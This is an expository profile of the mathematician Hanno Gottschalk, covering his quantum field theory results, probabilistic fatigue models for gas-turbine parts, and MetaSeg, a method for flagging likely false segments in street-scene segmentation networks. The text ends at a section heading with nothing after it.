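# Hanno Gottschalk: from mathematical physics to safe AI perception for automated driving

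## Career, posts and main collaborators

Hanno Gottschalk is a German mathematician who works on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) in automated driving. Since April 2023 he has been professor of Mathematical Modeling of Industrial Life Cycles at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin). He trained in quantum field theory, worked on gas turbines in Siemens's energy business for four years, and then taught stochastics, the mathematics of chance, at the University of Wuppertal for twelve years. He is known in AI safety mainly for methods that estimate which parts of a neural network's output for a street scene are likely to be wrong.

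Gottschalk works on an AI safety problem that already happens: a neural network processing a camera image can label a person as pavement and give no warning. Nobody knows how to build a network that never makes this kind of error, so a vehicle that relies on one needs a way to tell which outputs to distrust.

### Neural networks, perception and segmentation

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Images also enter it as numbers, since a digital camera records three for every pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Matthias Rottmann, a mathematician who worked with Gottschalk in Wuppertal, describes the training in the University of Wuppertal's *I don't yet see AI replacing humans*. Developers feed in a huge number of examples, such as a cat in ten thousand different positions, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters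 until the network's answers fit the examples. With enough examples the network begins to generalise, so it also recognises cats it was not trained on. Nobody writes down a rule for what makes a cat, so a safety inspector has no rule to read.

An automated vehicle's perception system turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, which other software uses to plan the route, steering and braking. A central task in perception is semantic segmentation, which Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, define as assigning each pixel of an image to a predefined class. Cityscapes, a collection of street images that many research groups use to train and compare their networks, has 19 such classes, including road, car and person. For each pixel, a network with parameters θ computes a probability distribution f_θ(y|x) over the classes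 y, given the image x. A pixel might get 0.85 for road, 0.10 for sidewalk and 0.05 spread over the other 17 classes. The network assigns each pixel its most probable class, and a connected patch of pixels with the same class forms a segment.

For each pixel, the probabilities add up to one across a fixed list of classes. A crate that has fallen off a lorry has no class of its own, so the network has to divide its probability among road, car, person and the rest. Shoeb and colleagues point out that networks in this position frequently give a wrong answer with high confidence. The probabilities are then far from the even split that would indicate uncertainty.

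Safety engineers have terms for the steps by which a network's wrong output leads to an accident. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), by Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, all at the car supplier Bosch, gives the example of a stop sign of a type missing from the training data. The gap has no effect until the vehicle encounters such a sign. The network then fails to recognise it, and the vehicle may not stop. People are in danger only at this last step. If the network mistook the sign for another that also requires stopping, its output would be just as wrong but would harm nobody. The paper also notes that many datasets contain no electric scooter riders. A network trained on such data would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian, although riders move much faster than people on foot.

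Standard training hardly accounts for such differences, because it minimises an average error in which, as Abrecht and colleagues explain, every example normally counts the same. Safety engineers instead measure risk by multiplying how often a situation occurs (exposure) by how bad the outcome is (severity). A network can therefore score very well on average and still fail in the rare situations that matter most. Statisticians can help with this problem, and Gottschalk was a statistician of sorts long before he worked on images.

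### From quantum field theory to a chair in stochastics

Gottschalk studied mathematics and theoretical physics in Freiburg and Bochum. He wrote his doctoral thesis, on scattering in quantum field theory, at the Ruhr University Bochum under Sergio Albeverio, a mathematician known for his work on probability theory and quantum physics. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Hanno Gottschalk* dates the degree to 1999, as does *Hanno Gottschalk (TU Berlin) on Automated Driving Using AI*, a profile by MATH+, Berlin's joint research centre for mathematics. His papers date the thesis to 1998, so he probably finished it the year before he received the degree.

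He then went to Bonn as a postdoctoral researcher and completed his habilitation there in 2003, again on quantum field theory. The habilitation is an academic qualification after the doctorate that usually requires another thesis or a body of published papers, and it was long the normal requirement for becoming a professor in Germany. His first two doctoral students finished in 2005 and 2006, one at Tunis El Manar and the other at Bonn.

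Gottschalk left theoretical physics but stayed in research. From 2007 to 2011 he worked in Mülheim an der Ruhr for the part of Siemens that is now a separate company, Siemens Energy, and the reliability of machine parts became one of his research subjects. In 2011 he became professor of stochastics at the University of Wuppertal.

Much of Gottschalk's work in Wuppertal was institution-building. He helped to establish the Institute for Mathematical Modelling, Analysis and Computational Mathematics (IMACM), which brings the university's applied mathematicians together, and was its spokesperson from 2016 to 2018. In its notice of his departure, *Hanno Gottschalk's farewell party* (2023), the institute traced many of its research collaborations to his initiative, though farewell notices tend to be generous. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists 17 doctoral students for him. Fifteen took their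 degrees at Wuppertal, ten of them between 2021 and 2024, by which time machine learning had become a main subject of his group.

### How he came to machine learning

In April 2019, Gottschalk said in the University of Wuppertal's *Artificial intelligence is not a replica of human intelligence* that he had come across artificial intelligence through his students. While teaching statistics, he developed a seminar that sent teams of students to small and medium-sized companies in the region. Each team received a specific task, analysed the company's data and presented its results. Over time, firms with more advanced technology joined, and Gottschalk turned the contacts into a network.

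The Bergisch Innovation Platform for Artificial Intelligence (BIT), named after the Bergisches Land, the region around Wuppertal, grew out of the network. Gottschalk founded it with colleagues from electrical engineering, the Velbert/Heiligenhaus campus of Bochum University of Applied Sciences, and data scientists in local companies. It started work in March 2019 with 2.7 million euros from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia and the European Union. The University of Wuppertal led the platform and received the largest share of the funding, and the companies invested 700,000 euros of their own.

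The arrangement met a need on each side. The university had no industrial data, Gottschalk said in the interview, and had to get it from companies that trusted it to respect data protection. The companies were short of people who could work with the data, and through the platform they could offer thesis topics and internships to students who were learning to do so. One partner, the quality and reliability management firm IQZ, took on the validation of AI ideas. Gottschalk also hoped that some of the data scientists he was training would found companies, with advice from the platform's entrepreneurs.

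In the same period the university set up an Interdisciplinary Centre for Machine Learning and Data Analytics. Gottschalk was its founding spokesperson together with Anton Kummert, who held a chair in electrical engineering and communications theory. The centre was part of a larger expansion that included six new professorships and a new computer science degree course focused on data science.

By the time of the interview, his own group was already working on automated driving, and he described its subject as the faults of AI and the limits of its usability. This work shares a requirement with data analysis for local firms. A statistician who hands an analysis to a client also has to say how sure he is of it, and in uncertainty quantification, each prediction of a neural network should likewise come with a measure of how far the user can trust it.

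### The Berlin chair

The post he took up in 2023 had been in preparation for nearly four years. On 18 June 2019 the Berlin Senate, the city-state's government, agreed to include three new professorships at TU Berlin in its draft budget for 2020 and 2021. Siemens (2019) announced the decision in *New professorships for future technologies in Siemensstadt*. The new professors were to research digital production in Siemensstadt, the district in the west of Berlin that grew up around the Siemens factories.

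They were to be based at the Werner-von-Siemens Centre for Industry and Science, a research cooperation between companies and scientific institutions. Siemens says research there takes place at the site of production so that ideas can go straight into industrial use. The centre's first three projects, on digitalisation, new materials and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), began in June 2020 with around 30 million euros from the Senate.

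TU Berlin advertised Gottschalk's chair that September, with applications due by 8 October 2020. European Women in Mathematics circulated the notice as *University Professor (W3)* (2020). The post was permanent and at W3, the top salary grade for German professors. The university wanted someone to develop mathematical methods that automatically generate models of industrial systems at several levels of detail, to identify the parameters of such models from data, and to work on error analysis and uncertainty quantification. The notice did not mention cars, cameras or neural networks. The job overlapped with Gottschalk's work in Wuppertal on error analysis and uncertainty, and his years at Siemens probably helped his application.

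He started on 1 April 2023, two and a half years after the closing date, and his was the first of the three professorships to be filled. At the centre he supervises the technology field "Digitalization". He also became a member of MATH+, where he heads two projects. One, with the TU Berlin mathematician Gabriele Steidl, is about generative AI that can produce artificial street scenes. The other trains neural networks on solutions of partial differential equations, which describe flows, heat and other physical processes, and is closer to the advertised purpose of the chair. Automated driving is still a large part of his research. The 2025 survey with Youssef Shoeb and Azarm Nowzad, which lists his TU Berlin address, is about obstacles on the road.

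### Collaborators in Wuppertal and in industry

Gottschalk has done most of his AI research in teams, and Rottmann is the person closest to the error-detection work. Rottmann led a junior research group for reliable and efficient artificial intelligence in Wuppertal, according to the university's page *PD Dr. Matthias Rottmann*. The group belonged to Applied and Computational Mathematics, next to Gottschalk's stochastics group. In August 2025 Rottmann became Professor of Practical Computer Science and Digitisation at Osnabrück University, though his projects in Wuppertal run until 2028. He explains the problem to general audiences with the example of a deer in the city centre. He says a network may misclassify an object because it is new, but also because a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar setting, and that a human observer would spot many of these mistakes at once.

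Rottmann is the first author and Gottschalk the last of a 2020 conference paper, *Prediction error meta classification in semantic segmentation*, which uses a second, small model to check whether a segment predicted by the first network is really there. Their co-authors included Pascal Colling and Robin Chan, doctoral students who both received their degrees from Wuppertal in 2022, and Fabian Hüger and Peter Schlicht, who worked on AI for automated driving at Volkswagen. Like the Bergisch platform, the collaboration brought a mathematics department together with a company that had a concrete problem, in this case one of the largest carmakers in the world.

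Chan continued to work on the subject after the doctorate. He co-wrote *Have We Ever Encountered This Before?* (2024) with Gottschalk, Shoeb, Nowzad and others, on searching recorded drives for types of road obstacles that were absent from the network's training data. Shoeb and Nowzad are at Continental, a large supplier of car parts and electronics, and Shoeb is also affiliated with TU Berlin. So Gottschalk's work with industry continued after the move from Wuppertal, with Continental in place of Volkswagen.

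### Tim Fingscheidt and the 2022 book

Tim Fingscheidt, an electrical engineer at the Technical University of Braunschweig, came to automated driving from speech transmission. According to his CV on the university's website, he took his doctorate in 1998, worked on speech and audio processing for Siemens mobile phones in Munich from 1999 to 2005, and spent another year in the company's research division before becoming a professor at Braunschweig in 2006. He heads the department for signal processing and machine learning there. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers elected him a Fellow in 2025 for his work on speech enhancement.

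He and Gottschalk helped write a survey on unsupervised domain adaptation, which a later review, *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), cites. Domain adaptation addresses a common problem in which a network trained on sunny streets in one country does worse on wet streets in another. Unsupervised methods adjust the network using unlabelled images from the new setting. This saves a great deal of money, because labelling an image by hand means assigning a class to every pixel.

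Fingscheidt and Gottschalk's largest joint work is *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving* (Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben, 2022), a 427-page open-access book that they edited with Sebastian Houben and published with Springer. Houben is also the first author of its opening chapter. The first part is a long survey of the field, and the second consists of technical chapters by authors from universities and industry. These chapters address questions that matter for getting a system approved. They ask how much data is enough for training and testing, when artificial images can replace labelled real ones, how to know that a network is uncertain, and what counts as a valid test. One chapter examines whether redundancy, meaning several perception systems side by side, helps in testing for better-than-human driving performance. Another simulates the flaws of real camera sensors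 to make synthetic training images more useful.

The survey in the first part, *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* by Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, is 76 pages long and has 41 authors, including Rottmann and Fingscheidt but not Gottschalk. It came out of KI Absicherung ("safeguarding AI"), a project in which the German Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy funded research on how to show that AI-based perception for automated driving is safe. The survey sorts the shortcomings of neural networks into categories, such as poor generalisation, implausible predictions and vulnerability to malicious inputs, then reviews methods for detecting, measuring or reducing each of them. Houben and colleagues wrote it for machine learning experts and safety engineers, who had been using the word "risk" in different senses. Two of the authors, Stephanie Abrecht and Matthias Woehrle of Bosch, later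 helped write the 2024 paper with the stop sign and the electric scooters.

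## Quantum fields and turbine cracks: the mathematics before AI

Before Gottschalk turned to neural networks, he worked on quantum field theory and metal fatigue. Both use the Poisson process, a random scatter of points in which the counts in separate regions are independent. In the work on quantum fields, the points are impulses in space and time that generate a field, and in the work on fatigue they are cracks on the surface of a turbine part.

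### Quantum fields made from noise

A quantum field theory describes particles as excitations of fields, in a way that fits both quantum mechanics and special relativity. Physicists routinely calculate with such theories, but it is very hard to prove that one with interacting particles exists as a consistent mathematical object. In the mid-1990s, mathematicians had examples in two and three space-time dimensions, but only partial and mostly negative results for the simplest kind of field in four dimensions (three of space and one of time).

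One approach, which goes back to Edward Nelson's work in the early 1970s, treats time as an imaginary number. Time then behaves like one more direction of space, and the quantum field becomes a random field, a quantity that varies randomly from point to point. Mathematicians can construct the random field and compute its correlation functions, which describe how the values at different points vary together. They then continue these functions back to real time.

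Gottschalk took this route in Bochum with his supervisor Albeverio and Jiang-Lun Wu, another mathematician there. Their 1996 paper *Convoluted Generalized White Noise, Schwinger Functions and Their Analytic Continuation* starts from noise whose values at different points are independent. Such noise has up to three parts, which are a constant, a Gaussian part and a Poisson part. The Gaussian part is a steady jitter. The Poisson part consists of separate impulses, each at a random place and of random strength, like raindrops of different sizes on a roof. If a region contains κ impulses on average, the probability of finding exactly n there is e^(−κ) κⁿ/n!.

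The field φ is the solution of an equation with this noise, η, on the right-hand side:

(−Δ + m₀²)^α φ = η

Here Δ is the Laplace operator, which compares the value at a point with the average around it. The parameter m₀ is a mass, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Solving the equation smears out the noise. Each impulse becomes a bump of a fixed shape G, and the field is the sum of these bumps. With purely Gaussian noise and α = 1/2, the field is Nelson's free field, whose particles do not interact.

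The Poisson part adds something that Gaussian noise cannot supply. Pair correlations, together with the average, determine a Gaussian field completely. To see whether a field contains more than that, mathematicians compute its truncated correlation functions, which measure what is left of the correlation between n points after they subtract everything that smaller groups explain. For more than two points, these functions have a simple form in the Bochum models:

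S(x₁, …, xₙ) = cₙ ∫ G(x₁ − y) ··· G(xₙ − y) dy

Here y is a possible location of an impulse, and the product is large if the impulse's bump reaches all n points. For Gaussian noise cₙ is zero, but if the noise has a Poisson part, cₙ is positive for every even n ≥ 4. Albeverio and Wu had already studied fields of this type, and with Gottschalk they interpreted the size of the Poisson part as a measure of interaction.

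### Positivity and the indefinite metric

A relativistic quantum theory has to satisfy requirements called the Wightman axioms, after the physicist Arthur Wightman. Albeverio and colleagues proved that their correlation functions, once continued to real time, meet nearly all of them. The laws are the same for observers who are displaced, rotated or in uniform motion relative to each other (invariance). Energies are never negative (the spectral condition). Measurements at two points that no light signal can connect do not disturb each other (locality). Events very far apart become independent (the cluster property).

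The missing requirement was positivity. Quantum theory represents the states of a system as vectors and computes probabilities from their inner products. If the system is in state a, the probability of finding it in state b is |⟨a,b⟩|² / (⟨a,a⟩⟨b,b⟩). This makes sense only if the squared lengths ⟨a,a⟩ and ⟨b,b⟩ are positive. In a theory with an indefinite metric, some vectors have a negative squared length. Suppose a vector (u, v) has squared length u² − v². Then the squared length of (1, 0) is 1, but that of (1, 2) is 1 − 4 = −3. If the system is in the first state, the formula gives a probability of −1/3 for finding it in the second.

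Physicists had nevertheless worked with indefinite metrics for decades, because the theory of light and electric charge leads to them. Albeverio, Gottschalk and Wu explain in *Models of Local Relativistic Quantum Fields with Indefinite Metric (in All Dimensions)* that describing charged fields in such theories conflicts with either locality or positivity, and that giving up positivity has generally worked better. An extra condition then selects the states that can occur, and the probabilities for these states are sound.

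The same paper, published in 1997, placed the Bochum models in this framework, which replaces positivity with a weaker condition. Under that condition, the theory still has an ordinary space of states with positive lengths. An operator called the metric operator reverses the sign of some directions in that space, which produces the indefinite inner product. The three mathematicians proved that their models satisfy the weaker condition for single-component fields in every space-time dimension and for certain vector fields in four dimensions.

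It remained to show that particles in such models could affect each other. The standard mathematical theory of scattering relies heavily on positivity, and without it the computed scattering amplitudes can grow with time instead of settling down. In *Scattering Theory for Quantum Fields with Indefinite Metric* (2001), Albeverio and Gottschalk stated conditions under which incoming and outgoing particles are well defined, and constructed models that meet them and have non-trivial scattering. These models can reproduce essentially any scattering matrix (the table of amplitudes for all possible collisions) if its transfer functions are polynomials. They can also approximate any set of measurements below a chosen energy to any accuracy.

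A family of models that can fit any measurements makes no predictions by itself. Albeverio and Gottschalk had expected indefinite-metric theories to be easier to construct, because their axioms have weaker consequences. The result shows how much freedom these theories gain by giving up positivity.

### The 2015 theorem

For almost twenty years it was unclear whether positivity always failed. The 1996 paper gave a counterexample only for noise whose Poisson part was large compared with the Gaussian part. Gottschalk found another partial result in 2001, for models with two kinds of particle, one more than twice as heavy as the other. A small Poisson part might still have given an interacting theory with proper probabilities, which would have been a major success.

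Albeverio and Gottschalk (2015) ruled this out in *Quantum fields obtained from convoluted generalized white noise never have positive metric*. In three or more space-time dimensions, the models have a positive metric only if the Poisson part is zero and α is at most 1/2. The field then has no interaction. It is free if α = 1/2, and if α is smaller it is a "generalized free field", roughly a mixture of free fields with different masses.

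The proof is short and uses a criterion that K. Baumann published in 1975. It depends on the difference between time-like momenta, which real particles with mass have, and space-like momenta, which no real particle can have. Baumann considered a theory that meets all the Wightman axioms, including positivity. He proved that its field must be a generalized free field if one of its truncated functions with an even number of points, four or more, vanishes whenever every argument except the first and the last contains only space-like momenta.

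The Bochum models pass this test because of the form of their truncated functions. Each function is a sum of terms, and in each term all the momenta but one must be those of real particles. With four or more points there are at least two arguments in the middle, so at least one of them would have to be both time-like and space-like, and the term is therefore zero. If positivity held, the field would then be a generalized free field, and all truncated functions beyond the pair correlation would vanish. But a Poisson part, however small, makes the four-point function non-zero, so positivity must fail.

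Albeverio and Gottschalk called the theorem an almost immediate consequence of Baumann's criterion, although nobody had drawn that conclusion since the first models of this type appeared in the 1980s. The theorem also covers the vector fields and the models with scattering. The models remain consistent examples of indefinite-metric theories, but the theorem ended the hope that this kind of noise would lead to an interacting theory with ordinary probabilities.

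### From impulses to cracks

By then Gottschalk had been applying Poisson processes to metal fatigue for several years. A metal part can break under loads far below its strength if they recur often enough. Starting and shutting down a gas turbine strains its parts and releases them, which counts as one load cycle. Tiny defects in the metal's crystals slide back and forth along certain planes and roughen the surface until a crack starts there. Engineers call this low-cycle fatigue. It is highly random because the crystals in the metal's grains point in different directions. Even in a laboratory, one specimen in a batch of identical ones can last ten times as long as another.

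The traditional method finds the most heavily strained point of a part and reads off its expected life from the Coffin–Manson–Basquin equation:

ε = (σ′/E)(2N)^b + ε′(2N)^c

Here ε is the strain amplitude, N the number of cycles until a crack starts, and E the stiffness of the metal. Engineers obtain the other constants from tests. The first term covers elastic deformation, which disappears when the load is removed, and the second covers plastic deformation, which is permanent. Safety factors must then account for the scatter and for the size difference between test specimens and real parts.

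Schmitz, Seibel and colleagues (2013), in *A Probabilistic Model for LCF*, replaced the single worst point with the whole surface. The team came from Siemens, the research centre in Jülich, the university in Lugano and Gottschalk's group in Wuppertal. Their model rests on three assumptions:

1. At most one crack starts at any one place and moment.
2. Two areas of equal size and equal strain have the same crack statistics.
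3. The numbers of cracks in separate areas and periods are independent.

These assumptions lead to a Poisson process. If we divide the surface and the period of use into many tiny cells, each cell has a very small probability p of producing a crack and almost no chance of producing two. Since the cells are independent, the probability that none of them cracks is the product of the factors (1 − p). This is very nearly e^(−λ), where λ is the sum of the probabilities p and hence the expected number of cracks. The same reasoning gives a probability of e^(−λ) λʳ/r! for exactly r cracks. This formula also describes the impulses in the quantum field models. Under the second assumption, λ is an integral over the surface, to which each patch contributes according to its own strain.

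Independence is the assumption most open to doubt. Schmitz and colleagues defend it by arguing that a new crack is too small to change the strain elsewhere, and that the model only has to hold until the first crack appears. They concede that the assumption fails within a single grain, which a crack crosses completely. In *Optimal Reliability in Design for Fatigue Life*, Gottschalk and Schmitz (2012) also accept that independence is disputable for cracks in general, but consider it valid up to the first one.

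### The failure probability and the size effect

The part counts as failed when its first crack starts. To get a formula, the team assumed that the expected number of cracks per unit of area after n cycles is (n/N_det)^m. N_det is the life that the Coffin–Manson–Basquin equation gives for the strain at that point, with constants refitted for the new model. The probability of failure by cycle n is then

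F(n) = 1 − exp(−∫ (n/N_det)^m dA)

where the integral runs over the whole surface. This is a Weibull distribution, a standard tool of reliability statistics. The number m describes the scatter: a small m means that lifetimes vary widely, and as m grows the model approaches the traditional one, in which every part has a definite life.

The formula also explains why large parts crack sooner than small ones. If the strain is the same everywhere, the integral is simply the area A times (n/N_det)^m. The characteristic life, by which 63 per cent of parts have a crack, is the n that makes this product equal to one:

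characteristic life = A^(−1/m) · N_det

If m = 2 and a specimen has a characteristic life of 10,000 cycles, a specimen with four times the surface has a characteristic life of 4^(−1/2) · 10,000 = 5,000 cycles, because it has four times as many places where the first crack could start. With m = 10, the same increase in surface would shorten the life by only 13 per cent, because lifetimes hardly vary and the extra surface adds few unusually weak spots.

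### Tests on RENE 80 and other metals

Siemens already had fatigue data at 850 °C from specimens of RENE 80, a nickel alloy for gas turbines. Schmitz and colleagues fitted the model to these data and used it to predict the lives of a new, smaller type of specimen. The large specimens had 2.86 times the surface area of the small ones. The prediction was very good at low strain, but at high strain the small specimens did not outlast the large ones by as much as the model predicted.

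The team had few data at high strain, so the discrepancy was not conclusive, but there is a physical reason to expect one. At low strain, plastic deformation concentrates in a few unfavourably placed grains, whereas at high strain the whole specimen deforms and individual weak spots matter less. The test was also not very demanding, because even with m = 2, a 2.86-fold difference in surface area changes the life by a factor of only 1.7, which is hard to see in data that scatter tenfold.

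In a follow-up, *Probabilistic Schmid Factors and Scatter of LCF Life*, Gottschalk, Schmitz and colleagues (2014) looked for the origin of the scatter. They tested RENE 80 specimens of three sizes and measured the crystal orientation of the grains in which cracks had started. The orientation determines the Schmid factor, the share of the applied stress that pushes the crystal planes past each other. Correcting for it reduced the scatter considerably, but the cracked grains had, on the whole, slightly lower Schmid factors than random orientation would produce. This counts against the idea, suggested by the reduced scatter, that the worst-oriented grain cracks first. A bad orientation shortens the life of a specimen but is not enough to start a crack. The results are also a reason for caution about the Poisson model, which needs a surface with many grains, because about 17 grains were enough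 to cover the smallest specimens.

Real turbine parts have notches and cooling holes, where stress is high at the surface and falls off steeply beneath it. The less stressed metal underneath slows the formation of cracks. In *Combined Notch and Size Effect Modeling in a Local Probabilistic Approach*, Mäde, Schmitz and colleagues (2017) added this effect to the model, fitted it to smooth and notched specimens of another nickel alloy, IN-939, and predicted the lives of specimens with cooling holes. The traditional method greatly underestimated these lives because it treats the whole surface as if it were as strained as the worst point. The new model predicted lives about five times as long for one hole pattern and fifteen times as long for the other, much closer to the test results.

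The model did less well when the team fitted it to gently notched specimens and applied it to sharply notched ones. The predicted lives were slightly too long for RENE 80, which is the dangerous kind of error, and they were too short for a rotor steel. Fitting the model to sharply notched specimens gave better results for both metals. Engineers using the model should therefore test specimens at least as sharply notched as the part.

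Schmitz, Rollmann and colleagues (2013), in *Risk Estimation for LCF Crack Initiation*, applied the original model to a complete component, a gas-turbine compressor disk with 44 identical segments. At 0.32 per cent of the characteristic life, measured in cycles, one segment had a failure probability of 0.006 per cent and the whole disk 0.27 per cent. These figures imply an m of about 1.7, so the worked example with m = 2 is realistic. The risk was concentrated at the flank where the disk bears its load, and more than 90 per cent of it came from 21 small patches of the computer model. None of the disks in service had failed. That agrees with the prediction but is weak evidence for it, since a much lower risk would probably have led to the same record.

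### Choosing the safest shape

Once a formula assigns a failure probability to every shape, an engineer can look for the admissible shape least likely to crack for a given material, loads and service time. Gottschalk and Schmitz called this the problem of optimal reliability. Such a shape might not exist, because among infinitely many shapes there could always be a slightly better one. The usual existence proofs did not apply, because fatigue depends on the stress at the surface, where the standard solutions of the elasticity equations need not give a well-defined value. Gottschalk and Schmitz proved that a best shape exists if the admissible shapes are smooth enough.

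Finding the shape least likely to fail requires a derivative, meaning the change in the failure probability when the surface moves slightly. The traditional method does not provide one. Suppose a part has two weak points, with lives of 10,000 and 10,100 cycles. The predicted life of the part is the smaller number, so an optimisation program strengthens only the first point. Once the second point becomes the weaker one, the program switches to it, and it may go back and forth without settling. An integral over the surface includes both points at every step and changes smoothly.

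Gottschalk and Saadi (2018) were the first to compute such derivatives numerically for this model, in *Shape Gradients for the Failure Probability of a Mechanic Component*. Using the adjoint method, they solved one additional system of equations to find the effect of moving each surface point, instead of repeating the simulation for every point. Their examples were a bent rod and a complicated turbocharger part.

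The project GivEn extended the approach to whole turbine blades and vanes. The German Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded it from 2017, and the project partners were Siemens, the German Aerospace Center and the universities of Trier and Wuppertal. Wind and solar power had made the work more urgent, because gas plants that fill gaps in their supply start and stop more often, and every start uses up some fatigue life. The project team's paper *GivEn* (Backhaus, Bolten and colleagues, 2020) describes a chain of six linked simulations, from gas flow and cooling to the probability of a crack.

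Reliability competes with other aims such as efficiency and low cost. The project therefore looked for Pareto-optimal shapes, which can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. In a trial with a simple ceramic part, the team varied the weight given to reliability relative to material volume, a proxy for cost, and obtained a range of shapes for a designer to choose from. They also reported that a newer model, based on the orientation of individual grains, predicted fatigue life more accurately than the Weibull formula, but it needed far more computing time and nobody had yet validated it for parts of arbitrary shape.

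Siemens also found a use for the derivatives in manufacturing. No two cast vanes are exactly alike, and a manufacturer normally scraps any whose measurements fall outside a tolerance band, even if the deviation is harmless. The derivatives let an engineer estimate from a 3D scan how a vane's deviations affect its fatigue life. The estimate is valid only for small deviations, so Siemens checked it against a direct recalculation for scans of 102 real vanes. The two agreed closely in every case.

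## Detecting the errors of a perception network

The fatigue model gives each patch of a turbine part its own share of the risk. From 2018, Gottschalk, Rottmann and their partners at Volkswagen took a similar approach to street scenes with MetaSeg, which estimates how likely each segment is to be false. In *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018) called this task meta classification because a second model checks the first.

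They counted a segment as false if it did not overlap any region that human annotators had given the same class. The usual measure of overlap is the IoU (intersection over union), the area that a predicted and a true region share, divided by the area they cover together. If a predicted person covers 100 pixels, the true person covers 120 and they share 80, the IoU is 80/140, or 0.57. The IoU ranges from 0 for a false segment to 1 for a perfect one.

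### How MetaSeg works

MetaSeg starts from the probabilities that the network computes for each pixel. With q classes and probabilities f(y), it turns them into two measures of uncertainty, the entropy E and the probability margin D:

E = −(1/log q) Σ f(y) log f(y)

D = 1 − f₁ + f₂

Here f₁ is the largest probability and f₂ the second largest. Both measures are 0 if one class has all the probability and 1 if every class has the same share. Between these extremes they can differ a lot. If a pixel's probability is split evenly between road and person, D is 1 but E is only 0.24, because the other 17 Cityscapes classes have probability 0.

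MetaSeg then averages E and D over each segment. Predictions are nearly always uncertain at the edge of a segment, even if the segment is correct, because two classes meet there. MetaSeg therefore also averages E and D separately over the boundary and the interior, which consists of the pixels whose eight neighbours all belong to the segment. Together with the segment's size and its ratio of area to boundary, this makes 15 numbers, to which the team added the average probability of each class.

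A logistic model uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the IoU is above 0, and a linear model uses them to estimate the IoU itself. Fitting the models requires images that people have labelled, but afterwards MetaSeg needs only the network's output. Each model has only a few dozen weights, so an inspector can read them.

Here is an invented example with three classes and two segments that the network has labelled as persons:

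| | Small segment | Large segment |
|---|---|---|
| Size in pixels | 3 × 4 = 12 | 10 × 20 = 200 |
| Interior and boundary pixels | 2 and 10 | 144 and 56 |
| Interior probabilities (person, road, car) | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 |
| Interior entropy E | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Interior margin D | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Area divided by boundary, r | 1.2 | 3.6 |

Suppose the fitted logistic model has the score s = 2 − 5D + 0.5r and converts it to a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The small segment scores −1.9, which gives a 13 per cent probability of being real. The large one scores about 3.4, which gives 97 per cent. A linear model such as 0.8 − 0.8D + 0.02r would predict IoUs of 0.10 and 0.80. Treating the boundary separately matters here. If D is 0.75 at the edge of the large segment, its average over the whole segment is 0.27, three times the interior value, although the network classifies the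 person with high confidence.

### Results on street scenes and brain scans

The team tested MetaSeg on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes with two versions of DeepLabv3+, then a leading segmentation network. One version used a large network called Xception65, and the other used MobilenetV2, a faster and less accurate network for mobile devices. A quarter of the 45,194 segments from the Xception65 version were false, compared with 42 per cent of the 42,261 from the MobilenetV2 version.

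For the logistic model, Rottmann and colleagues reported the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen real segment scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. For the linear model, they reported R², the share of the variation in IoU across segments that the model accounts for.

| | AUROC, MetaSeg | AUROC, average entropy only | R², MetaSeg | R², average entropy only |
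|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes, Xception65 | 87.7% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 49.0% |
| Street scenes, MobilenetV2 | 86.8% | 76.7% | 81.5% | 49.1% |

The higher figures in the paper's summary, an AUROC of up to 91.55 per cent and an R² of up to 84.15 per cent, come from a second test, on brain scans with tumours. The gain there was smaller than these figures suggest. MetaSeg judged 88 to 89 per cent of the segments correctly, but a rule that calls every segment real would have been right for 86 to 88 per cent.

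In the street scenes, MetaSeg detected 6,851 of the stronger network's 11,331 false segments and 14,976 of the weaker network's 17,671. Its overall accuracy was 82 per cent for the stronger network and 79 per cent for the weaker one, which implies that it also wrongly flagged about one in nine of the stronger network's real segments and one in four of the weaker network's. A vehicle could not simply delete every flagged segment, because some of them are real.

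### What became of meta classification

The group soon extended MetaSeg to video, where flickering from frame to frame suggests that a segment is wrong. In *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation*, Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues (2019) tracked segments over up to ten earlier frames and raised the AUROC by five percentage points compared with linear models on single images. Much of the gain probably came from switching to gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and benefited little from the extra frames. More usefully, the IoU model hardly needed human labels. It reached an R² of 86.9 per cent when trained only on the output of a stronger network, compared with 87.0 per cent with human labels.

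Later work kept the idea of a second model but changed its inputs or design. In *Uncertainty and Prediction Quality Estimation for Semantic Segmentation via Graph Neural Networks* (2024), Heinert, Tilgner and colleagues, also from Wuppertal, judged each segment together with its neighbours. *MetaErr* (2026) replaced the small second model with ResNet50, a large image network. In *MetaToken* (2024), Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk applied meta classification to programs that describe images in words and sometimes mention objects that are not there. The inputs included each word's probability and position in the text, and how strongly the program's computation drew on the image. The AUROC reached 92.1 per cent.

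A test from October 2026 was less favourable. In *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted an adapted MetaSeg to the output of three networks on Cityscapes, then applied it to images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The AUROC fell from 84 to 71 per cent for a DeepLab network, and it also fell for the other two. A safety case that relied on the Cityscapes figures would therefore overstate how well MetaSeg works in bad weather.

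Kang and colleagues also tested three networks on four sets of images, removing the most suspicious tenth of the segments in each image and counting the false ones that remained. MetaSeg left more false segments than a rival model in ten of the twelve comparisons, and the other two showed no clear difference. But the rival was also a logistic model that used the size, shape and class probabilities of each segment, so the result counts against the inputs chosen in 2018 more than against meta classification.

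### The people a network overlooks

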